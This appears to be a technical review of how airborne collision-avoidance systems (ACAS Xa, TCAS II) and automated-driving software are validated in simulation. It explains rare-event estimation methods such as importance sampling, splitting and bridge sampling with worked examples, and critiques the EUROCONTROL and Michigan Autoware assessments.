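For TCAS II on straight paths, the three probabilities on the right are almost 0, 0.0048 and 1. With *q* = 0.1, the result is 0.0109, close to the simulated 0.0111. The conventional average, which puts a 90% weight on both crews complying, gives about 0.0005, more than twenty times lower. The calculation with *q* assumes that the crews respond independently, but if they can see each other, both may be more likely to ignore their advisories in the same encounter.

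The comparison between the systems also changes as the simulation becomes less idealized. On paths with both turns and vertical changes, ACAS Xa had 38% fewer NMACs than TCAS II with perfect sensors and standard pilots. Adding sensor errors reduced the advantage to 13%. With pilots who may ignore an advisory but can reconsider, ACAS Xa had 24% more NMACs than TCAS II.

Stroeve drew speeds, turn rates and accelerations evenly from fixed ranges, so awkward manoeuvres are far more common in his encounters than in real traffic. His results therefore do not show that ACAS Xa would be worse in service. He cites a EUROCONTROL validation that used encounters from a model of European traffic and found ACAS Xa 16–24% safer when pilots comply and 47% safer when one of them does not. The synthetic encounters are better for finding conditions in which a controller is fragile than for estimating how often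 they occur.

### Slow pilots and remote pilots

A late response to an advisory can be worse than no response. *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* (Stroeve, 2025) plots an encounter between two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa. They pass with 659 ft of vertical separation if both pilots respond in the standard way, and 450 ft if the second pilot does nothing. But in a run where the second pilot responds slowly, that aircraft is just starting to level off when the system reverses its advice and orders a descent. The first aircraft has meanwhile begun to climb, and the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Simulations that include only standard pilots and pilots who ignore every advisory would not reveal this failure.

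The remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft may also have to follow guidance on keeping a safe distance, well before any resolution advisory. The 2025 paper simulates two drones whose paths cross at 45 degrees at the same speed. One remote pilot follows ACAS Xu's guidance exactly, with a total delay of 12 seconds, and that drone keeps turning back and forth without ever getting past the other. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) found in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* that such deadlocks depend on the geometry of the encounter and the settings of the pilot model. A real remote pilot might give up on the guidance and pass behind the other drone, so assuming perfect compliance here could make the system look worse than it is.

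## Computing the rate of a rare failure

Once engineers have chosen an encounter model and a pilot model, the controller has a definite failure probability in simulation. They have to estimate it from a finite number of runs, and because a good controller rarely fails, the sampling error can be larger than the estimate. Even a small sampling error is not evidence that the models resemble real traffic.

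### Plain Monte Carlo

If *k* of *n* independent encounters from the nominal distribution end in failure, the estimate *k*/*n* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true failure probability. Dividing the square root of the variance by *p* gives the relative error:

√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

Since *np* is the expected number of failures, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means 100 million runs if *p* is 10⁻⁶. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, for which the same precision requires 100 billion runs. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) includes a car-racing simulation that takes up to a minute per run.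 At a minute per run, 100 million runs would take 190 years on one processor.

The formula assumes independent runs. For the set in which Stroeve found only 66 near mid-air collisions, it would give a relative error of 12%. But his runs repeated each encounter 20 times, and repeats tend to end the same way, so the real error is probably larger.

If no run fails, the estimate is zero and the formula is useless, but the analyst can still rule out high values of *p*. The probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the 3 is −ln 0.05). After a million runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound is therefore 3 × 10⁻⁶, and a bound of 10⁻⁶ requires three million. The bound holds only for a fresh sample, so it does not apply if developers find a failure, fix the controller and repeat the same encounters until none fails, because they have then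 selected the clean result.

### Sampling dangerous encounters more often

Most runs in a plain simulation are wasted on encounters in which the controller was never going to fail. For example, a hypothetical controller might handle routine encounters well but have trouble with one rare manoeuvre by the other aircraft.

| | Routine encounter | Rare manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability | 0.999 | 0.001 |
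| Probability of failure | 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |
| Contribution to *p* | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total failure rate is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, so estimating it with a 10% error takes 2 million plain runs. Only about 2,000 of those runs contain the rare manoeuvre, and they produce nearly all the failures.

Importance sampling replaces the nominal distribution *P*₀ with another distribution *q*, called the proposal, in which dangerous encounters are more common. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if encounter *x* ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Then

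*p* = Σ *P*₀(*x*) · *I*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*P*₀(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *I*(*x*)

Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the value unchanged and makes the sum on the right an average over encounters drawn from *q*. The analyst can draw *n* encounters from *q*, give each failure the weight *w*(*x*) = *P*₀(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and divide the total weight by *n*. This estimate is correct on average as long as *q* can produce every failure that *P*₀ can.

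In the example, suppose the analyst samples both types of encounter equally often. A routine failure then has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, and a failure after the rare manoeuvre has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If type *i* has nominal probability *P*ᵢ, failure probability *f*ᵢ and sampling probability *q*ᵢ, the variance contributed by a single run is

Σ *P*ᵢ² *f*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ − *p*²

The variance of the estimate from a single run is about 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, or 118 times *p*². Averaging over *n* runs divides the variance by *n*, so a relative standard error of 10% takes about 12,000 runs instead of 2 million.

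The ideal proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to how often it would happen in normal operation:

*q*\*(*x*) = *P*₀(*x*) · *I*(*x*) / *p*

Every run then fails and has weight exactly *p*, so a single run gives the right answer. As O'Kelly and colleagues point out, nobody can use this distribution, because writing it down requires knowing *p*. Most practical methods try to approximate it.

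An approximation can fail to reduce the variance, however. In the example, 99.8% of failures follow the rare manoeuvre, but sampling the two types in that proportion raises the weight of a routine failure to about 500 and gives exactly the same variance as plain Monte Carlo. Nearly all of that variance comes from routine failures, which are very unlikely to appear in the sample. In a study of 12,000 runs, the chance that any routine encounter fails is about two in a million, but one such failure would raise the estimate to more than 800 times the true value. Almost all other studies would get within a few per cent. The best split between the types is 59% routine and 41% rare, which needs 11,500 runs, so equal sampling is close to optimal.

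### Learning a proposal from earlier runs

Usually nobody knows in advance which encounters are dangerous, so the cross-entropy method learns a proposal iteratively. It needs a continuous margin *f*, such as the smallest time to collision, where failure means *f* ≤ γ for a threshold γ.

1. Simulate a batch of encounters from the current proposal, starting with the nominal distribution or something close to it.
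2. Sort them by margin and pick out the most dangerous few per cent, even if none of them is a failure. Their largest margin becomes a temporary threshold, which may not go below γ.
3. Fit a new proposal to these encounters, counting each one according to its weight *P*₀/*q*.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches γ and the proposal settles down. Then estimate *p* from weighted runs.

The temporary threshold lets the method work even if the first batch contains no failures. Step 3 makes the proposal resemble the distribution of failures as closely as its form allows, but it does not minimise the variance. If the method could adjust only the share of rare manoeuvres in the example above, it would set that share to 99.8%.

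O'Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a 2 km stretch of motorway with the car under test and five others. The proposal controlled the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, together with 404 parameters of the neural network that drove the other cars. For a controller that used laser measurements instead of camera images, the learned proposal produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling and reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16. Learning the proposal took 100 batches of 5,000 simulations, and the final estimate used another 100,000, for a total of 600,000. A sixteenfold reduction in variance makes the final estimate as precise as one from 1.6 million plain runs, but a twofold reduction makes it only as precise as one from 200,000, which is fewer than the total number of simulations used.

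Simpler problems allow much larger gains. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) cites earlier work in which the cross-entropy method made lane-change tests 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than simulating ordinary driving. The motorway test had about 500 random variables, and importance sampling generally becomes harder as the number of variables grows.

### Splitting and bridge sampling

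Splitting breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. If one encounter in ten gets within some distance of failure, one in ten of those gets closer still, and so on for six stages, the failure probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. The analyst estimates each fraction separately and multiplies them.

To get enough encounters for the next stage, the method copies those that passed the last one and makes small random changes to the copies. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the copies distributed according to the nominal distribution, conditional on having passed the stages so far. If the stages were independent, 5,400 runs in each of the six would be enough for an error of 10%, for a total of about 32,000 runs instead of 100 million. In practice, the method needs more than 32,000 runs because copies of the same encounter remain similar for a while.

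Splitting also depends on near misses leading to failures. In the two-type example, the closest harmless passes might all be routine encounters in which the agents happened to come near each other. Copying and slightly changing these encounters would not produce the rare manoeuvre.

Bridge sampling replaces the hard cut-offs with a penalty that grows gradually. Let *m* be the distance from failure, *f* − γ, or zero for a run that fails. At stage *k*, the method multiplies the nominal probability of each run by exp(−β*ₖm*). With β = 0 this is the nominal distribution, and as β grows, safe runs become rarer until almost only failures remain. The total probability left after the penalty, *Z*ₖ, shrinks from stage to stage. If *h* = exp(−(βₖ − βₖ₋₁)*m*/2), then

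*Z*ₖ / *Z*ₖ₋₁ = (average of *h* over runs from stage *k* − 1) / (average of 1/*h* over runs from stage *k*)

The product of these ratios and the share of runs in the last stage that fail is *p*. The estimate is accurate when neighbouring stages produce many of the same runs. Sinha and colleagues increase this overlap with a neural network that maps the runs of each stage onto a standard bell curve. They also use the gradient of the margin to find small changes that make a run more dangerous.

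The comparison covers several problems, and on each problem every method had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations. The table lists the mean squared relative error over ten repetitions, so 0.01 corresponds to a relative error of about 10%.

| Test problem | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge sampling, no network | Bridge sampling with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
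| Rocket landing in gusts | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.095 |
| Car racing | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

On the rocket problem, where failure means landing more than 15 m from the centre of the pad, splitting reduced the squared error about 34-fold and the full bridge method about 108-fold. On the hill problem, splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo because the failures form an extremely irregular region, which small random changes explore poorly. The hill controller came with a formal proof that it would reach its goal from any of a range of starting positions at zero speed. It failed only because Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover.

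Many simulators cannot calculate the gradient of the margin. For the racing problem, Sinha and colleagues used an approximate statistical model of the margin instead. A collision-avoidance system might be harder, because a tiny change in the sensor readings can switch the advisory from climb to descend and change the miss distance abruptly.

### Proposals that depend on the current state

An aircraft encounter can include a new random draw every second, and a drive through a city can include thousands of draws. A proposal distribution set in advance for all the draws would have to describe an enormous space. Choosing a new proposal at each step, based on where every agent is at that moment, is easier.

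Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, show that the weight then has a simple form. The behaviour of the controller and the physics of the simulation are the same under both distributions and cancel, which leaves

*w* = *P*₀(*x*₁ | *s*₁)/*q*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) · *P*₀(*x*₂ | *s*₂)/*q*(*x*₂ | *s*₂) · …

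where *s*ₜ is the state at step *t* and *x*ₜ the random draw made there. Nobody needs to see inside the controller to calculate this. The drawback is that small variations multiply. If the average squared weight is 1.1 at each step and the steps are independent, it is 117 after 50 steps and more than 10²⁰ after 500.

With the ideal proposal, this variation cancels out. Let *v*(*s*) be the probability that a run now in state *s* will end in failure. It is 1 if the run has already failed, 0 if it has ended safely, and otherwise the average of *v*(*s′*) over the possible next states *s′*. The ideal proposal for the next draw is

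*q*\*(*x* | *s*) = *P*₀(*x* | *s*) · *v*(*s′*) / *v*(*s*)

Each step then has the weight *v*(*s*)/*v*(*s′*). Over a whole run the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value of *v* at the start, which is *p*.

This also explains why sampling rare manoeuvres 99.8% of the time went wrong earlier. The figure is right for the first draw, since 0.001 × 0.05 / (5.0 × 10⁻⁵) is 0.998, but the ideal proposal also changes the probabilities of later events. If it draws a routine encounter, with a weight of about 500, it then draws the one-in-ten-million sequence of events that makes that encounter fail. This multiplies the weight by 10⁻⁷, so the final weight is again *p*. If only the type of encounter is chosen this way and the rest is left to chance, a routine encounter keeps its weight of about 500.

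Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, calculated an approximate *v* for a car turning left at a T-junction with another car on the main road. They divided position and speed into 15 values each, which gave 900 states per car once the lane and the driver's signals were included. They worked backwards from the collisions, much as the ACAS X table is computed. With four other cars, a table of all combinations would be far too large, so they computed *v* for each pair of cars and trained a neural network to combine the results. In both tests, their method found more failures than plain sampling or the cross-entropy method.

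If *v* were exact, the analyst could read off *p* at the starting state without running anything. An approximate *v* is still a good guide to where the failures are, and the weights correct for its errors.

Delecki and colleagues drop the table and train a neural network to choose the proposal directly. They tested it on a controller that balances a pendulum upright while random forces push it. In a comparison based on 200 trajectories, plain sampling produced no failures, while the trained proposal produced falls to both sides. Corso, Kim and colleagues use reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Choosing a proposal differs from searching for the single most likely failure, because estimating *p* requires all the failures in the right proportions.

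### Changing one driver's behaviour at a time

The Michigan traffic simulation keeps the weights under control by interfering as little as possible. Liu and colleagues calculate, for each nearby vehicle and each move *u* that it could make next,

*V*(*u*) = *P*₀(*u* | *s*) · *P*(crash | *s*, *u*)

and add up *V* over all of a vehicle's moves to get its criticality *C*. The simulator then makes dangerous moves more likely for the vehicle with the highest criticality. Everyone else drives normally, so their moves do not affect the weight. If no vehicle has a criticality above zero, the simulator changes nothing. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes the approach as importance sampling of a few critical variables, with all the others left as they were.

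Suppose the driver in the next lane has three possible moves, and the proposal is an equal mixture of the nominal probabilities and *V*/*C*.

| Move | Nominal probability | *P*(crash) | *V*/*C* | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 2.0 |
| Change lanes with plenty of room | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| Cut in sharply | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.833 | 0.417 | 0.0024 |

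If the crash probabilities are right, the ratio *V*/*C* is the ideal state-dependent proposal, a result that *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) also derives. Calculating those probabilities exactly would require knowing how the controller reacts, so Liu and colleagues use a model of a human driver in place of the controller. As a result, *V* can be zero for a move that makes the controller crash if a human would handle it easily. Such a move can still be sampled from the nominal half of the mixture.

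The formula that Liu and colleagues print for their proposal does not include that half. They describe it as a weighted average of the nominal probabilities and *V*/*C*, but both the 2025 version and the 2026 version give

*q*(*u* | *s*) = ε · *V*(*u*)/*C*, with ε = 3000

The values of *V*/*C* add up to 1, so these would add up to 3,000 and cannot be probabilities. A formula that fits the description is *q* = ε*P*₀ + (1 − ε)*V*/*C*, with ε between 0 and 1. The software might multiply the probability of a dangerous move by 3,000 and give the remaining probability to normal driving, but that is a guess. The formula matters because the estimated crash rate is unbiased only if the software draws from a proper distribution that gives every possible crash some probability, and calculates the weights from that same distribution. The simulation platform is open source, so a reader could check this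 in the code.

Liu and colleagues state that the method speeds up testing by orders of magnitude, citing *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021). Feng, Yan and colleagues write that testing ordinarily requires hundreds of millions of miles, and they report a significant reduction.

### How importance sampling goes wrong

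Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate that looks precise, whereas too few plain Monte Carlo runs usually give an obviously poor result, such as two failures or none.

Suppose the routine encounters in the two-type example contain a second dangerous manoeuvre that the analyst does not know about. It occurs in 0.0005 of all encounters, and the controller fails in 20% of those. This adds 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, so the true value is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The analyst still samples "routine" and "rare" equally and simulates 12,000 encounters.

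About three of those encounters will contain the unknown manoeuvre, and there is a 55% chance that none of the three fails. In that case, the analyst sees about 300 failures, all with the same small weight, and reports 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 6%, although the true value is three times as high. If one encounter with the unknown manoeuvre does fail, it has a weight of 1.998, while each of the other failures has a weight of 0.002. The estimate rises to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, and that one encounter accounts for 77% of it.

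A standard error calculated from the sample cannot account for failures missing from it. Importance sampling is still unbiased here, but only because large overestimates in about 45% of such studies offset underestimates in the other 55%.

The imbalance can be far more extreme when the proposal concentrates on one kind of failure. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, illustrate the problem using two separate failure regions that are about equally likely. In a one-dimensional version, let *x* follow a standard bell curve, with failure when *x* is above 4 or below −4, so that *p* is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who has found only the failures above 4 might shift the curve so that its centre is at 4. About half the runs now fail, and the estimate quickly settles at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value. A failure below −4 would have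 a weight of at least 26 billion, but it occurs less than once in 10¹⁵ runs. Bai and colleagues instead find the most likely point in each failure region and sample around all of these points.

The motorway results of O'Kelly and colleagues may show a mild case of this. They estimated the probabilities of four dangerous events, each more common than the last, once with their learned proposal and once with a much longer plain simulation. The figures below are for the laser-based controller, in units of 10⁻⁶ with one standard error.

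| Threshold γ | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Three of the four cross-entropy estimates are lower than the plain ones, and at the 0.19 threshold the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. For a second controller, which used camera images, all four were lower, one by more than half (19.0 ± 3.1 against 43.2 ± 9.0, in units of 10⁻⁵). Chance could explain some of this, particularly since the estimates at different thresholds share the same runs. But the learned proposal boxed the car in, made the cars behind it 20% faster and halved the variance of the starting conditions, so it could easily undersample other ways of getting into danger.

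### Checking the weights

The *effective sample size* measures whether a few runs dominate the estimate. It is calculated over the failures:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of failures, and the relative error is about one divided by its square root. In the example with the unknown manoeuvre, 300 equal failures have an effective sample size of 300. Adding the one heavy failure reduces it to 1.7, a clear sign that the estimate is too unreliable to use. But if none of the heavy encounters fails, the effective sample size stays at 300, so a high value does not rule out a problem.

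Another simple check is to average the weights over all runs, including the safe ones. The average should be close to 1. An analyst who sampled only the known rare manoeuvre would get 0.001, because the proposal covers only a thousandth of normal operation. The gap between the average and 1 shows how much of normal operation was left unsampled, but not whether it contains failures.

Using several proposals makes it less likely that all of them miss the same failures. Corso, Kim and colleagues train a family of proposals and weight each run by the average of all of them, not just the one that produced it:

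*w*(*x*) = *P*₀(*x*) / [(*q*₁(*x*) + … + *q*_M(*x*))/*M*]

A failure that is nearly impossible under one proposal then gets a moderate weight if another proposal covers it. If the nominal distribution is among the *M* proposals, no weight can exceed *M*, which limits the variance. Bounding the weights does not make unknown failures easier to find. In the two-type example, equal sampling keeps every weight below 2, but 12,000 runs still have a 55% chance of showing no failure from the unknown manoeuvre, because only about three runs contain that manoeuvre. Proposals that all started from the same early failures may also all miss the same failures.

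The most direct check on the weighted estimate is plain simulation, because it doesn't depend on a proposal distribution. In the example, 100,000 plain runs would produce about 15 failures, whereas the weighted estimate predicts 5. Autoware's simulated crash rate is about 1,000 times the human benchmark, so plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in roughly 33,000 miles, which makes a full check practical.

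If the controller is much safer, plain simulation produces too few failures for this check, and the analyst has to compare the two methods on a more common event. The analyst can, for example, count passes within 1,000 ft instead of 500 ft, or raise the time-to-collision threshold as O'Kelly and colleagues did. If a looser threshold makes both kinds of failure in the example ten times as common, 10,000 plain runs are enough to reveal the same discrepancy of 15 to 5. Agreement on the more common event is less conclusive, because a manoeuvre that causes few of the moderately close passes may still cause most of the collisions.

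## Two published assessments from start to finish

The two assessments follow similar steps but need very different levels of precision. European regulators had to choose between two collision-avoidance systems that both prevent most near mid-air collisions (NMACs), so a difference of 20% mattered. A University of Michigan team tested driving software and found that it crashed about a thousand times as often as a human driver.

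### ACAS Xa against TCAS II

EUROCONTROL wrote the *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The report compares TCAS II version 7.1 with a revision of ACAS Xa, change proposal 1. The team ran both in CAVEAT, the simulator that Stroeve also used, and mainly looked for measures on which ACAS Xa was significantly worse.

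The European encounter model, CREME, supplied nine million encounters for the safety comparison. In all of them the aircraft passed within 500 ft horizontally, so only their vertical separation determined whether an NMAC occurred. The simulated pilots gave the standard response, except in some runs where both aircraft were equipped and one pilot ignored the advisories. Running all combinations of encounters and equipment took about three months on cloud computers.

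EUROCONTROL describes the encounters as equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. Each encounter lasts roughly 70 seconds, so the simulated flying totals only about 175,000 hours. A rough calculation may explain the larger figure. The safety model is based on 22,876 recorded encounters from 12 million flight hours, all with a horizontal miss below half a nautical mile. If those misses were spread evenly, 16% would be below 500 ft, or one per 3,200 flight hours. At that rate, nine million encounters with misses below 500 ft would correspond to 29 billion hours.

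However, 6.6 million of the nine million encounters are between two equipped aircraft at 5,000–13,500 ft. EUROCONTROL oversampled these encounters about fiftyfold to study a suspected weakness, then scaled the results back down. There is therefore much less evidence for the rest of the airspace than a reader might infer from the figure of thirty billion hours.

### Risk ratios by equipment and pilot response

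After scaling, the encounters contained 3,835 NMACs without any collision-avoidance system. In about 2,280 of these, both aircraft would carry a system, which leaves about 1,555 where only one aircraft would. The third row of the table below follows from these numbers by subtraction. The other figures are EUROCONTROL's, from simulations without surveillance noise.

| Encounters | TCAS II risk ratio | ACAS Xa risk ratio |
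|---|---|---|
| All, pilots follow advisories | 0.049 | 0.037–0.042 |
| Both aircraft equipped, pilots follow advisories | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| One aircraft equipped, pilot follows advisories | about 0.12 | about 0.09–0.10 |
| Both equipped, one pilot ignores advisories | – | up to 47% lower than TCAS II |

The lower end of each ACAS Xa range applies when the other aircraft has ADS-B, equipment that broadcasts its position. ACAS Xa had 24% fewer NMACs than TCAS II in that case, and 16% fewer when the other aircraft had no ADS-B.

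Nearly all of this advantage comes from encounters with unequipped aircraft. When both aircraft had a system and both pilots complied, only about 4 of the 2,280 original NMACs remained, and the two systems did not differ significantly overall. Pairing an ACAS Xa aircraft with a TCAS II aircraft gave similar results.

The team also simulated 149,000 encounters like Überlingen, in which two aircraft climb or descend together and one does not follow advisories. ACAS Xa was significantly safer than TCAS II when both aircraft were equipped. The evidence was weaker when only one was equipped, with a confidence of just over 92%. The source of these encounters is unclear. EUROCONTROL attributes them to a new model, but says elsewhere in the same document that it had no time to use that model.

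### Where ACAS Xa did worse

In the oversampled category, ACAS Xa had more NMACs than TCAS II, with more than 99% confidence. The increase consisted of induced NMACs. In several of the worst cases, two aircraft were both climbing or both descending, and ACAS Xa told one to level off even though this took it through the other's altitude. EUROCONTROL judged the increase acceptable because it was about a tenth of the overall benefit.

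The problem also appeared with unequipped aircraft once the team added surveillance noise. At 5,000–13,500 ft, against aircraft without ADS-B, ACAS Xa's total risk was 39% higher than TCAS II's, with 94% confidence. The team used the maximum noise the equipment standard allows, so the real difference may be smaller.

These confidence levels need careful interpretation. EUROCONTROL ran both systems on the same encounters. For events it could count, it tested only the encounters where the outcomes differed. If neither system is better, each difference is equally likely to favour either one.

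Pilots are advised to slow their climb or descent to 1,500 ft per minute before levelling off near other traffic. In recorded encounters where they had done so, ACAS Xa still issued six alerts and TCAS II issued one. If ACAS Xa also alerted in the encounter where TCAS II did, there were five encounters in which only ACAS Xa alerted. If each system were equally likely to be the one that alerted, the chance of it being ACAS Xa all five times would be 1 in 32, which gives a confidence of 96.9%. EUROCONTROL rounds down, so the published figure is 96%.

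But the team chose the direction of each test after seeing which system had done worse. The chance of five differences all pointing the same way, in either direction, is 1 in 16. A published confidence of 95% should therefore be about 90%, and the 94% above should be about 88%. Results above 99% are hardly affected. EUROCONTROL mostly shows its 95% intervals as bars on graphs and doesn't print the limits. Some of the bars may extend only 1.64 standard errors either way, which covers 90%.

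Another possible bias favours ACAS Xa. The team added altimeter errors after each simulation, a shortcut that Stroeve found understates NMACs more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. If this shortcut missed 5% of the TCAS II NMACs and 17% of the ACAS Xa NMACs, both within the ranges he found, the 16% advantage would shrink to about 4%. His result may not carry over, because both aircraft in his encounters were equipped, whereas most of the remaining NMACs in the European study involve an unequipped aircraft.

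### Fewer alerts, including some that pilots might want

The alert comparison used 1,628 encounters from radar recordings. In each one, at least one of the two systems had issued a resolution advisory in simulation. Selecting encounters this way avoids the bias in the earlier American comparison, which used only recordings where TCAS had alerted. ACAS Xa reduced advisories from 1,624 to 638, a 61% reduction. When one aircraft was levelling off 1,000 ft from another, a common cause of unwanted alerts in Europe, the reduction was 86%.

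Some of the missing alerts were in very close encounters, of which the recordings contained 86. Near airports, an encounter counted as very close if the aircraft passed within half a nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically. The limits were wider at higher altitudes. TCAS II failed to issue a corrective advisory in 2 of the 86 encounters and ACAS Xa in 13.

The European research programme SESAR had set a limit of 5%, or about four encounters, and classed it as a mandatory requirement for ACAS Xa. Working groups from the American and European standards bodies accepted the failure in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk. EUROCONTROL treated the SESAR limits as guidance, because SESAR had written them for developing the system, not approving it. The missed alerts all occurred when the aircraft were converging very slowly.

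ACAS Xa also gave pilots less warning in some encounters with unequipped aircraft. In 104 of these encounters, it did not issue a traffic advisory at least five seconds before the resolution advisory, compared with 71 for TCAS II.

### When the recordings and the model disagree

For the alert measures, the team could compare radar recordings with 200,000 encounters from the version of CREME designed for studying alerts. The results did not always agree:

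| Measure, ACAS Xa compared with TCAS II | Radar recordings | CREME |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution advisories | 61% fewer | 45% fewer |
| Deviations of more than 300 ft from the original path | 39% more | 24% fewer |
| Reversals, all encounters | more | fewer |
| Level-offs through an unequipped aircraft's altitude | more | fewer |

On the last three measures, the model and the recordings give opposite results about which system is better. EUROCONTROL generally prefers the recordings in such cases because they leave less room for distortion. For deviations above 600 ft, it advises readers not to trust the model's result, even though that result is statistically significant.

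The last row is the most worrying because those level-offs caused the extra NMACs at 5,000–13,500 ft. If the safety version of CREME also produces too few of the encounters that lead to these level-offs, it underestimates the induced risk of ACAS Xa. The recordings are not enough to determine whether it does, because real near collisions are too rare for a direct comparison. They contain level-offs of this type that reduced the vertical separation, but none caused an NMAC.

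MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the French aviation consultancy Egis Avia checked samples of CREME encounters with their own simulators. Neither found a problem serious enough to stop the study. These checks make it less likely that the encounters are unrealistic or that a simulator error went unnoticed, but the published risk ratios come from CAVEAT alone.

EUROCONTROL lists several other limits. The traffic dates from 2015–2016 plus one day in 2018, and the simulations include no wind and no future kinds of operation. They involve only two aircraft at a time, so the conclusion for larger groups relies on American tests. The thirty billion hours apply only to the logic that chooses advisories. For the software that tracks other aircraft, developers had run tests on tens of thousands of flight hours, often from flight trials. EUROCONTROL mentions two recent tracking faults in TCAS II equipment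 that careful validation had missed and that took more than a year to find and correct.

### Autoware in simulated city traffic

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a virtual copy of the Mcity test track, in daylight and good weather with a speed limit of 30 mph. They gave it the exact positions of all nearby road users, so the results apply to its prediction, planning and control but not its cameras or other sensors.

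The first part resembles a driving test and covers 14 basic skills, such as reacting to a car that cuts in. For most skills, the team calculated from each case's starting conditions how hard the car would have to brake or accelerate, or how quickly it would have to change lanes, to avoid a collision. They graded the difficulty using thresholds based mainly on recorded human driving. They left out trivial or unsolvable cases and sampled the hardest of the rest more heavily. This produced 783 cases, each run three times. A single collision meant failing the skill.

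Autoware passed six skills and failed eight:

| Failed skill | Runs | Ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 99 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 153 | 71% |
| Vehicle turning left across the car's path | 297 | 56% |
| Vehicle entering a roundabout in front of the car | 222 | 46% |
| Turning right | 111 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 120 | 7% |
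| Vehicle turning right into the car's path | 216 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 3% |

The individual runs explain some of these failures. Autoware never steered away from the oncoming vehicle in any of the 153 runs. In the collisions with vehicles entering the roundabout, it usually reacted within 1.5 seconds but then hardly braked. Its average deceleration was 0.5 m/s² or less in 96 of the 102 collisions.

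A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Autoware passed the cut-in test with no collisions in 36 cases. If its true collision rate were 2.6%, its failure rate in the left-turn test, it would still have had a 39% chance of passing, assuming all three runs of a case end the same way. The left-turn test had 91 cases, so it was more likely to reveal an occasional failure.

The pass criterion also depends only on collisions. Autoware passed the test in which a parked vehicle partly blocked the lane, although it drove past without stopping in a third of the runs, once leaving a gap of only 24 cm. It passed the traffic-light test even though it went over the stop line every time it stopped.

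The team chose these cases for their difficulty, so the percentages are not crash rates. In the second part, Autoware drove laps among simulated road users whose mistakes the team had calibrated to crash records. Importance sampling made dangerous situations more common. After about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles.

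Liu and colleagues do not report a confidence interval for Autoware's crash rate in their text, or the number of crashes or miles used to estimate it. If a lap were one mile long, 3,500 ordinary laps would produce about 10 crashes, giving a relative error of about 30%. Importance sampling should reduce this error, but readers would need the weights to calculate by how much.

### Why the 2025 figures were different

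The same group had already published a crash rate for Autoware in March 2025, in the paper by Sun and colleagues that introduced the simulation platform.

| | March 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware, crashes per mile | 4.16 × 10⁻³ | 3.01 × 10⁻³ |
| Human benchmark, crashes per mile | 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ratio | about 2,240 | about 1,000 |
| Simulated human drivers, crashes per mile | not given | 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ |
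| Source of the benchmark | not given | Michigan crash records, 2016–2021 |
| Laps or test episodes | about 6,000 | about 3,500 |
| Computing time | 936 hours | 936 hours |
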